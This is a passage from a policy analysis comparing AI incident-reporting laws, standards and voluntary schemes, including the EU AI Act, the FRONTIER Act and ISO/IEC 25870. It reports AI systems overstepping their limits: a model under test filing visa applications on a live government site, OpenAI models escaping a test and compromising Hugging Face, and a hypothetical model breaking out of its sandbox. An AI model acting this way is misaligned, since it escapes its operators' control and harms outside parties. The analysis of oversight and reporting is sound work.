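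General-purpose models have a separate template. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates it to 4 November 2025 and reports that its fields follow the code of practice. The draft guidance for high-risk systems does not cover these models, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. So even a single Act has led to two forms for serious AI incidents.

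### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving one office the power to set formats across the United States. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, and that Democrat Lori Trahan was among its original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

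The bill would place heavier requirements on larger developers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. All frontier developers would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model. The large ones would also need an annual audit, and the very large ones would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

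These provisions would give the Under Secretary strong versions of most of the powers needed to impose a common format. The office could demand reports, require additional content and have the reports checked, and violators could be fined. A verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would help because almost all published evaluation scores come from only one party.

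The bill would also let a regulator see evaluation results that are too sensitive to publish. A developer could redact its public report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it would have to explain the redaction and send the Under Secretary a complete copy.

The power over the form of reports is weaker. The Under Secretary "may" set "the approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, including those on the theft of a dangerous model, but has no deadline and would break no law by never doing so. By contrast, the Under Secretary "shall" write rules within 180 days on developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and which modifications count as substantial. The bill also requires a large developer's annual registration, which lists its owners, offices and contact details, to be in the form that the Under Secretary prescribes.

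A developer that used the wrong format might also escape a fine. The $1 million penalty applies to violations of the bill's reporting section, but the power to set formats is in the rulemaking section. A developer that filed on time but ignored the official form could argue that it had not violated the reporting section, though a court might well reject this argument. The Under Secretary could also avoid the problem by making each field of the form a required piece of information, since the reporting section lets regulations require "additional information" about an incident.

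The rule for model reports is firmer but vague. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to publish its release date, supported languages, intended uses, risk assessments and their results, among other things. The bill then requires "the summaries described in this subsection" to be in a machine-readable format, but the subsection describes a report and no summaries. The word may be left over from California's law, which requires large developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments at the corresponding point.

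Even if the rule covers the whole report, requiring reports to be "machine-readable" would not make them comparable. Suppose Larkfield publishes a JSON file with a field called "cyber_score" and the value 62, and a rival publishes a spreadsheet with a column called "exploit success" and the value 0.71. A computer can read both files, but the bill doesn't require either company to state how many attempts the model had, how the tester counted refusals, or whether the two companies used the same test. Those details caused most of the trouble with published evaluations.

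The outside verifiers might add to the variety. Each licence applicant would propose its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two verifiers could both pass this review and then test competing models in different ways. There are good reasons to allow this, since nobody yet knows the best tests and verifiers should be able to improve them. But their reports would be comparable only if the minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary would have to write, included some common measurements.

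The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. A state might argue that the word "new" exempts older laws, but the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for the AI systems they buy.

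This preemption would both help and hinder common formats. Developers would have one federal recipient and one definition of an incident. But if the Under Secretary chose not to prescribe a form, California could not require its own, and reports would still differ from one company to the next. The one remaining option would be the exception for state purchasing, which would let a large state refuse to buy from developers that did not report in its preferred format.

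### Twenty visa applications

In 2026 an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The incident is a useful case for judging these laws because it was serious enough to matter but not a catastrophe. The model acted on the outside world, and officials may have had to sort out the applications.

Article 73 would almost certainly not require a report, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market and this was a model under test. Even for a product on sale, 20 bad applications are far less serious than a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A report could be required if the model had used real people's details without permission, because that might breach laws that protect fundamental rights. The company would then have up to 15 days to report, and on the draft template it would tick the box for infringement of those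 laws. It would also have to estimate the "number of users affected", which, read literally, might be zero because the people named in the applications were not users.

Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident, so the result is much the same. The fact that the model was under test might not be a complete defence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that OpenAI had to report that incident, although they warn that the Act may not cover future ones. But OpenAI's models damaged another company's systems, while nothing in the bare facts of the visa case suggests damage.

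The code of practice would still have some effect. As Hennis explains, it covers near misses, which the Act does not mention, and a developer that has signed it must reconsider its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. The visa applications could reasonably count as a near miss. They would then belong in Anthropic's own risk assessment. The AI Office might never receive a separate report, though Anthropic could choose to file one, as OpenAI did over the wiki.

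California's law would not apply either. It covers loss of control only when that causes death or bodily injury, and the applications did not cause catastrophic harm. Its deception provision applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so sending bad forms to a government office would not qualify. New York's version should lead to the same result once it takes effect.

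The FRONTIER Act is the hardest to apply. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but does not define the phrase. If the testers told the model to practise on a copy of the website and it went to the real one, "loss of control" seems a fair description. If they gave it the live address by mistake, the model did roughly what they asked. Two developers could have the same experience and, in good faith, read the law differently, so that only one appeared in the government's annual incident statistics.

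If the episode did count, Anthropic would have 72 hours to report it after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. It would have to give the date, why the event qualified and whether it involved internal use of the model. It would not have to give the number of applications, the country concerned or the instructions given to the model, unless a regulation added those fields. These duties would apply only if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a model that took less computation to train could do the same thing and fall outside the law.

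None of the laws in force clearly requires a report, and only one bill might, depending on how an undefined phrase is read. Legislators understandably want a high threshold for reporting, to avoid overwhelming regulators with trivial reports. But in other industries near misses far outnumber harmful events, and other developers could learn from early warnings such as an agent accidentally acting on a live website. Even a good reporting form would not help if the law never required anyone to fill it in.

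### Do these laws multiply formats?

Critics argue that legislation worsens the lack of common formats. Legislatures require reports but mostly don't specify their format, and each new law adds another recipient, another deadline and a slightly different list of contents.

Suppose, for example, that someone steals the weights of Larkfield-2 but has not yet hurt anyone with them. Larkfield would not have to report the theft to California, because the state's law covers theft only when it results in death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have 72 hours to report. The EU's code treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and allows five days. If the thieves then used the model to disable a hospital and a patient died, Larkfield would also have to report to California and, from January 2027, to New York. European totals would therefore show more thefts than Californian ones,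 even if every company reported honestly to both.

Industries with their own reporting laws face further overlap. A&O Shearman note that EU financial firms already report major computer incidents on standardised templates under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. For AI systems in finance, the AI Act adds a reporting duty only where an incident involves fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. This limits duplication, but a bank's computer failures and its discriminatory lending go into separate archives, even though the same faulty model could cause both.

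Legislators copy a lot from one another, which weakens an otherwise strong objection. The FRONTIER Act has the same four categories of incident as California's law and most of the same reporting fields. A single American form could therefore serve every recipient. It would have the date, the reason the event qualifies, a description and a box to tick if the incident involved internal use of a model. California's law also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, so a company might satisfy both governments with one filing.

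Small differences in wording can greatly change what companies must report. California's law limits "loss of control" to incidents involving death or injury, which are rare. The FRONTIER Act omits that limit, so its definition might include a test on the wrong website. The two laws look nearly identical in a table of fields, but they would produce very different numbers of reports. A shared form could include a field for whether anyone died or was injured, so that an analyst could pick out the incidents that meet California's narrower definition. An analyst could not recover the broader set from reports filed under California's law, because that law never required companies to report the other incidents.

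### Can regulators add the form later?

Supporters of legislation reasonably answer the criticism that these laws neglect format by arguing that it makes more sense for the law to create the duty and the penalty first, and for a regulator to write the form once it has seen some reports. Legislatures are poorly suited to designing data fields, and statutes are hard to correct.

Europe has some examples of this working. Article 55 took effect in August 2025, and the Commission published a template for it three months later. The Commission is also consulting on a template for the assessments that certain users of high-risk AI must make of its effects on fundamental rights. Uuk reports that these users will have to use the template once it is final, and that it will become an automated online tool. The Commission is inviting users to try it out first. The consultation closes in January 2027 and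 the duty begins that December, so the template should be ready well before anyone needs it.

Other parts of the same Act have moved away from binding formats. The original text gave the Commission power to adopt a binding template for the plans that companies use to monitor high-risk systems after release. The amending law removed that power before the Commission had used it. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, harmonised conditions should be binding "only where strictly necessary", and companies would gain the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The change followed complaints from companies and officials about the burden of the Act.

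A common format is also harder to introduce late, because companies build their own systems to meet a new duty and each will then prefer a format that matches its own. Perset and colleagues warned countries about the same problem with aligning late. Developers have already had nearly a year to settle on their own ways of writing California's reports, and a federal regulator would have to ask some of them to change.

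The reply is therefore convincing where a law requires a named body to write the form by a certain date, and much less so where the law merely permits it. A deadline can be missed, as it was for the guidance on Article 73, but it gives legislators and courts something to enforce. Congress would need to amend the FRONTIER Act only modestly, by changing "may" to "shall" in the provision on formats, setting the same 180-day deadline as for the other rules, and replacing "machine-readable" with a requirement to use one published schema. The Under Secretary would still have to follow the ordinary limits of administrative law, and would still need people, whom the bill does not identify, who know enough about evaluations and incidents to choose the fields.

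## The case for formats written by standards bodies

Standards bodies already bring together people who know enough to choose the fields for a common format. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, governments and universities. Supporters want those experts to write one text that any legislature can refer to. California, New York and the EU could keep their own triggers, deadlines and fines, while a developer filled in the same fields for all of them.

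No single legislature can impose a common format across countries, but an American agency and a European one can both adopt a standard that neither of them owns. A standards committee can also revise a list of harm types without waiting for a parliament to amend a statute. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a proposal that Britain's national standards body put out for comment, warns that countries will otherwise develop separate frameworks. This has already begun, since the EU alone has two templates for serious AI incidents.

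### From the OECD's list to an ISO draft

The proposal grew out of the OECD framework for incident reports. An expert group began work in 2023, with more than 60 members and co-chairs from NIST, the European Commission and a Slovenian research institute. The group drew its 88 candidate criteria from the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its product recalls portal and its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from the news, and from the independent AI Incident Database.

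Ten criteria made the final list because they appeared in at least three of the four sources. Perset and colleagues added 19 others that they considered essential, such as details of the person submitting the report. Three of the four sources belong to the OECD, which weakens the overlap as evidence of wide agreement. But according to BSI, 44 countries then approved the framework by consensus, which is broader approval than any other AI incident format in this debate has received.

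The framework makes reports easier to compare mainly by offering fixed answers. Severity has five levels, from "hazard" to "disaster", and there are seven named types of harm. Other fields are open text. In the invented case of the double-booked operating theatres, Larkfield and the hospital would both tick "healthcare and public health" as the infrastructure affected. They could still report 3 and 140 people, because the framework does not define who counts among the "affected stakeholders". They would no longer disagree about when the incident ended, but only because the framework's single date field is for the first known occurrence.

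In spring 2025 the OECD asked SC 42 to turn the framework into an international standard. The project, ISO/IEC 25870, started on 6 July 2025 and has a target date of 19 October 2027, according to Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the project's editor, who works at NIST. The working draft has 36 data elements in five categories:

- administrative information
- incident information, the largest category, which describes the harm
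- AI system information
- incident analysis
- other

The drafters want to keep the standard compatible with the OECD's 29 elements, so that a country that starts with the OECD list should not have to discard its records. They have also compared the draft with American and European reporting systems for medical devices, catalogues of software vulnerabilities, the AI Act and California's SB 53. Garris presents the standard as a complement to such systems. For example, a medical device form could use the standard's fields to describe the AI involved.

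The draft defines an incident more broadly than the OECD does. It covers any event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", including near misses, whereas the OECD would call many near misses hazards. Software could convert reports between the two definitions as long as the ISO version keeps the OECD's severity field, which separates hazards from incidents. Without that field, an analyst could not tell from the form alone which reports the OECD would count as incidents.

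Garris says the standard will not cover when an incident requires a report, who must report it and to whom, or how a reporting system should work and who should run it. These omissions make agreement possible, because countries with very different laws can accept the same description of an event. They also limit what the standard can achieve, because California and the EU would still count different thefts of model weights even if they used identical forms.

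The published scope does not mention encoding either. Two organisations could both follow the standard and still be unable to read each other's files automatically, unless a regulator or a later standard added a schema.

ISO lists the project at stage 20.00, its code for a newly registered project, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. The text still has to become a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft, and national bodies can demand changes before publication.

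### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ISO standards are voluntary, but a US agency can make one compulsory by incorporating it by reference into a regulation. If an agency had the power to set the form of AI incident reports, it could require developers to use the 2027 edition of ISO/IEC 25870, which would then have the same legal force as if the agency had printed every field in the regulation. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the reference, and the text must be reasonably available to the people it affects. The reference covers only a particular edition, so if SC 42 revised the standard in 2030, developers would have to keep using the 2027 edition until the agency changed its rule. This prevents a private committee from rewriting federal law, but it can leave an outdated format in force.

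The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119 describes a consensus body as one with open participation, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. It defines consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous.

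This preference matters only once an agency has decided to set a format, because neither the 1995 law nor the circular requires one. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Under Secretary of Commerce chose to set a format for incident reports, the 1995 law would favour ISO/IEC 25870 over a form officials wrote themselves. The OECD's list would probably not get the same preference in the meantime, because the OECD is a group of governments rather than a voluntary standards body.

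The EU relies on a softer mechanism called the presumption of conformity. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies can choose another method, but they then have to show that they meet the legal requirements, so most have a strong reason to use the standard.

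If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning any. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

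| Route | Who acts | If a company prefers another format |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference (US) | An agency with power over the form of reports | It violates the regulation |
| Presumption of conformity (EU) | European bodies write the standard and the Commission cites it | It must show that it meets the law in another way |
| Common specifications (EU) | The Commission writes the text | It must justify its method as at least equivalent |

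The European mechanism does not currently extend to incident forms. The Commission's 2025 request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the AI Act, all on high-risk systems, but not Article 73, on reporting serious incidents. Article 17 requires companies to have procedures for making those reports, but companies with excellent procedures can still submit different information. For general-purpose models, Article 55 allows for a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. The 2025 request did not ask for one, and developers rely on the code of practice instead.

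### What the committees have produced

The first European standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, is now in use. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing the standards, describes it as requirements for a company's quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Because it governs how a company organises its work, it will do little to make safety reports comparable. Standards on most of the other articles in the Commission's request are still to come.

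The history of EN 18286 also suggests that one international text may not satisfy every legislature. ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The Commission rejected it as a way of meeting Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's, so Europe wrote its own standard.

An incident format may fare better, since countries can agree on how to record a date or an injury without agreeing on how companies should manage risk. A&O Shearman also report that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to align with the OECD framework. But helping to draft a common format does not commit an institution to using it. A Commission official co-chaired the group behind the OECD framework, and the Commission's own template still has different fields.

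Another ISO/IEC project could improve the evidence behind incident reports. ISO/IEC 24970, now a final draft, sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European bodies are considering the same text, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists incident investigation among its main uses. In the hospital case, investigators might learn from such logs what the booking agent did on 2 March. They would then depend less on replays, which gave Larkfield and the hospital different results.

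For evaluations, ISO and IEC have published a technical specification, TS 4213, on measuring how well machine learning models classify things. It suits a system that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, but it doesn't specify how many attempts a model should get at breaking into a network. Their 42119 series covers AI testing more generally and includes work on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but neither it nor TS 4213 gives OpenAI and Anthropic a shared set of danger levels.

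Some U.S. legislators want NIST to organise similar work. The U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026) would create a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST convene companies, researchers, standards bodies and others to define terms such as "hazard", "incident" and "adverse event". NIST would also support standardised ways of reporting flaws and set up a national database or adapt an existing one.

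H.R. 9333 defines a flaw broadly, including conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety or security, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed would probably qualify. The bill would give Anthropic a place to report the episode and a form to use, but reporting would be voluntary.

For incidents, the bill would only require NIST to bring people together to consider a voluntary process, and to assess whether tracking incidents is useful and worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years.

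The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 unanimously, along with the READ AI Models Act, in a session that Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates to 25 June. Under the READ AI Models Act, NIST would run a pilot programme to develop voluntary templates for documenting models. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. If H.R. 9333 passed, it could add a set of American definitions alongside ISO's. NIST would be well placed to prevent this, because one of its staff is editing the ISO draft and under the bill it would have to consider compatibility with existing standards.

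### Slow drafting

Standards take years. The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the first one appeared in the Official Journal almost three and a half years later. If the committee meets its target, ISO/IEC 25870 will have taken just over two years from its formal start and almost five from January 2023, when the OECD group began. By then, developers will have been subject to California's reporting law for more than 21 months and New York's for nine.

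Late standards can also delay the law. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were not ready, and legislators agreed. A company that dislikes a new rule therefore has some reason to prolong the technical discussion, though there is no evidence here that any did.

Standards bodies can reasonably defend their pace on incident reports. Agreement among dozens of countries takes time, and governments are often late too, as the Commission was with its guidance on Article 73. The OECD has already published its 29 elements. A regulator that wanted a common form could use them now and add the new ISO elements in 2027, since the wait is mostly for formal status and a few extra fields.

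The reply is much weaker for evaluations, because a test of hacking ability may not make sense in five years, while a field for the date of an incident still will. A standards body could more safely standardize what testers must disclose, such as the number of attempts and the time limit, and let others update the tests.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry with *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

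The Commission answered that writing technical specifications requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the results. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the European AI committee, JTC 21. The questionnaire is useful evidence but not conclusive, because a headcount is a poor guide to who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting, and some of the "independents" might have corporate clients. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim of dominance or the Commission's reply.

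Groups representing other interests have some influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to that standard from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards in all fields, and the European trade union confederation €366,000. Those sums pay for some expert time, but a large technology company could easily spend more on AI standards alone.

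The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The record accompanying the European Commission's reply (2026) lists the outcome as no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness.

The complaint has less force against ISO/IEC 25870, because governments and an international organisation started the project and its editor works for a public institute. Companies could still weaken the text in later rounds of comment, for example by resisting fields that identify the model involved. The OECD framework already makes the system's name optional, so critics should check whether the final standard does the same.

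### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies usually sell their texts. iTeh Standards' shop page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a PDF for purchase. Charging for a standard seems hard to defend when it helps determine whether a company has complied with the law. Campaigners have challenged this in American and European courts, most prominently Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online.

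In Europe, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. On that reading, people can request EN 18286 now but could not have done so while the committee was writing it. The Commission also maintains that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The public can comment on drafts during a formal enquiry stage, but has no general right to see how the committee reached them.

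American courts have ruled differently. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a state could not claim copyright in the official annotations to its laws, because they were the work of its legislature. That reasoning does not directly cover standards written by private bodies. But in 2023, in a case that three standards bodies had brought against Public.Resource.Org, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that it was fair use to post standards that agencies had incorporated by reference online for free, for non-commercial purposes. The standards bodies kept their copyright, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow the decision.

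The standards bodies reply that sales fund their work. If every standard became free once a law referred to it, they would lose income on the texts that matter most to the public, and might have to charge experts more to take part. That would favour large companies and increase their dominance. The argument is plausible, but the bodies in the American case could not produce an economic analysis showing that years of free posting had harmed their market. Many standards bodies also let people read incorporated standards online without downloading them.

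Read-only access is adequate for a lawyer checking a clause but much less useful for a data format, because programmers need to copy field names and permitted values into software. A small hospital or a volunteer database may also not want to buy a standard in order to report an incident. The OECD's 29 elements are free to download and reuse, and the ISO draft is supposed to remain compatible with them, so the paywall would mainly affect the additional fields and revised definitions. ISO and IEC already give away some of their information technology standards and could do the same with this one. A regulator could also make free access a condition of adopting the standard.

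## The case for voluntary convergence

ISO does not expect to finish its incident standard until October 2027. Supporters of voluntary convergence think AI developers can agree on something useful sooner. The developers already run the tests and investigate the incidents, and they may share more if nobody can fine them for what they share.

The argument from expertise has some support. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, technical expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies". People who have run dangerous-capability tests know that details such as how refusals are handled matter, yet the FRONTIER Act doesn't require them. But CNAS also calls the status quo insufficient, because the government is "playing catch-up". The concentration of expertise is a good reason for company engineers to help write a format, but it doesn't follow that companies should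 decide whether to use it.

Voluntary groups can also move quickly. Six days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, technology companies formed an alliance. On 4 August, it published a draft scheme for sharing reports of such incidents. The first European standard for the AI Act took almost three and a half years, although the comparison is not quite fair because a draft is much easier to produce than an agreement.

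Supporters mainly argue that voluntary convergence encourages candour. The Frontier Model Forum lists penalties, lawsuits and competitive disadvantage among the fears that discourage sharing. A developer might tell a confidential exchange about a near miss that it would report to a regulator only if required. Often it isn't required to, as with the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed.

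American aviation's confidential reporting system supports the argument for protecting people who report. But NASA collects the reports on its own standard forms, with separate versions for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, so people can be protected from punishment and still be required to use a set format. The need for candour is therefore a reason to limit how regulators use reports, but it has little bearing on who should design the forms.

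### Five voluntary efforts

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, comes closest to specifying a set format. Its drafters consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is meant to help developers present results clearly and to help outsiders judge whether a model report has enough detail to show how rigorous the tests were. It includes examples of good answers and a three-page template.

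A developer can ignore STREAM without penalty, but outsiders can grade its reports against the standard and publish the grades. Uptake is hard to judge from outside because a developer can follow much of the standard without mentioning it. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 show a limit of this approach. Both explain how the company handled refusals in its biology tests, which is the kind of detail STREAM is meant to elicit, but the two models' scores on those tests still aren't comparable.

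The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers what its members may share and lets recipients use that information for nine purposes, including improving safeguards, planning for incidents and designing evaluations. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much members share.

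The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes three categories of information but doesn't specify a set of fields. It also doesn't mention a penalty for a member that shares very little. A company outside the Forum doesn't receive the information. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum said that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The brief nonetheless makes a good argument for common definitions. It warns that if the law defines incidents vaguely, companies will interpret the term differently and nobody will be able to compare their reports. The same would happen in a voluntary exchange. If one member calls every successful jailbreak a vulnerability and another counts only those that work repeatedly, a count of vulnerabilities across the Forum would mean very little.

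In August, the new alliance drafted a scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. One of those companies had itself been a victim of the kind of incident the scheme covers. Organisations would confidentially submit details of security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse them, notify anyone affected, and look for safeguards that fail repeatedly across its membership.

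*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the draft's principles, which include independent governance, so that no single vendor can control the findings, and reviews that cover everything from the model to its human operators. They do not include a common reporting form. SAFE might publish lessons from the reports as machine-readable policies and reusable tests, but the reports themselves could still arrive as letters. The alliance would probably need a form to find recurring failures among 120 organisations, so it may well write one later.

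Jacob Krell, a security director whom Muncaster quotes, explains why existing channels are poorly suited to incidents involving AI agents. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor can issue a patch and the flaw gets an identifying number. If an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be nothing to patch, and the agent may not do the same thing again. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because the news rarely covers an agent that tests a boundary and fails.

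In October 2026, three US agencies published a definition that covers many such cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable agents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which:

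- one or more agents take significant actions
- neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agents to take them
- the actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight

A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

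This is considerably broader than the AI Act or California's SB 53. The visa applications would probably qualify, unless the testers had given the model the live address by mistake, in which case they had arguably instructed it to file them.

However, the agencies did not describe control incidents consistently. In its press release, NSA (2026) says that they involve actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Suppose Larkfield-2, the invented model from earlier, breaks out of its test environment, and an engineer shuts it down before it reaches anything else. The escape is a control incident under the guidance but apparently not under the press release, because it had no real-world impact. The visa applications are easier to classify under the press release, because they reached a real government office and presumably nobody intended that, whatever address the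 testers had typed.

Each organisation also sets its own severity scoring under the guidance, which leaves incident severity scores to future work. Larkfield could therefore rate an escape "level 2" while a competitor rated the same event "level 4". NIST held a workshop on managing incidents in May with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing among the areas that still need work. NSA says the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but no rule requires them to.

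The White House Accord has the most political weight but covers reporting the least. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

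The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

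These minimum standards are the companies' own. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Six companies could therefore meet the deadline with six different standards, and their six auditors could write six kinds of report. The companies could avoid this with fairly little effort by putting one reporting template into all six contracts. This would be easier before the auditors start than after they have developed their own methods.

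| Effort | Does it fix a form? | What happens to a company that ignores it? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes, a three-page template for chemical and biological tests | Outsiders may criticise its reports |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No, only categories of information and permitted uses | It does not receive members' information |
| SAFE (draft) | Not in its published principles | It would miss the shared analysis |
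| Federal practices | Partly: they define incidents and near misses but leave severity scoring to each organisation | Nothing |
| White House Accord | No | It may face public criticism, and perhaps regulation later |

The possibility of regulation may be the strongest of these pressures. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. If companies believe this, they have a reason to show that voluntary commitments work. Any success of the Accord would then be weaker evidence for leaving companies alone, because they would be acting under the threat of regulation.

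None of the three groups includes all the leading developers. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum and to the alliance behind SAFE but have not signed the Accord. Nvidia and SpaceX signed the Accord but are not among the six companies in the Forum's exchange. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published SAFE, so the scheme did not include the companies whose models caused the summer's most publicised incidents, which had prompted it.

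### Two companies that each want the other to switch

Companies can fail to agree on a shared format even when they all want one. Suppose Larkfield and a competitor, Norwick, each record incidents in their own format. A shared format would be worth 4 to each company, because their engineers could learn from both sets of reports. A company that switched to the other's format would lose 1. The table shows each company's net gain, with Larkfield's figure first.

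| | Norwick keeps its format | Norwick switches |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield keeps its format | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Larkfield switches | 3, 4 | −1, −1 |

If only Larkfield switches, it gains 4 − 1 = 3 and Norwick gains 4. If both switch, they swap formats and each loses 1. Each company would rather switch than have no common format, but would prefer that the other switch.

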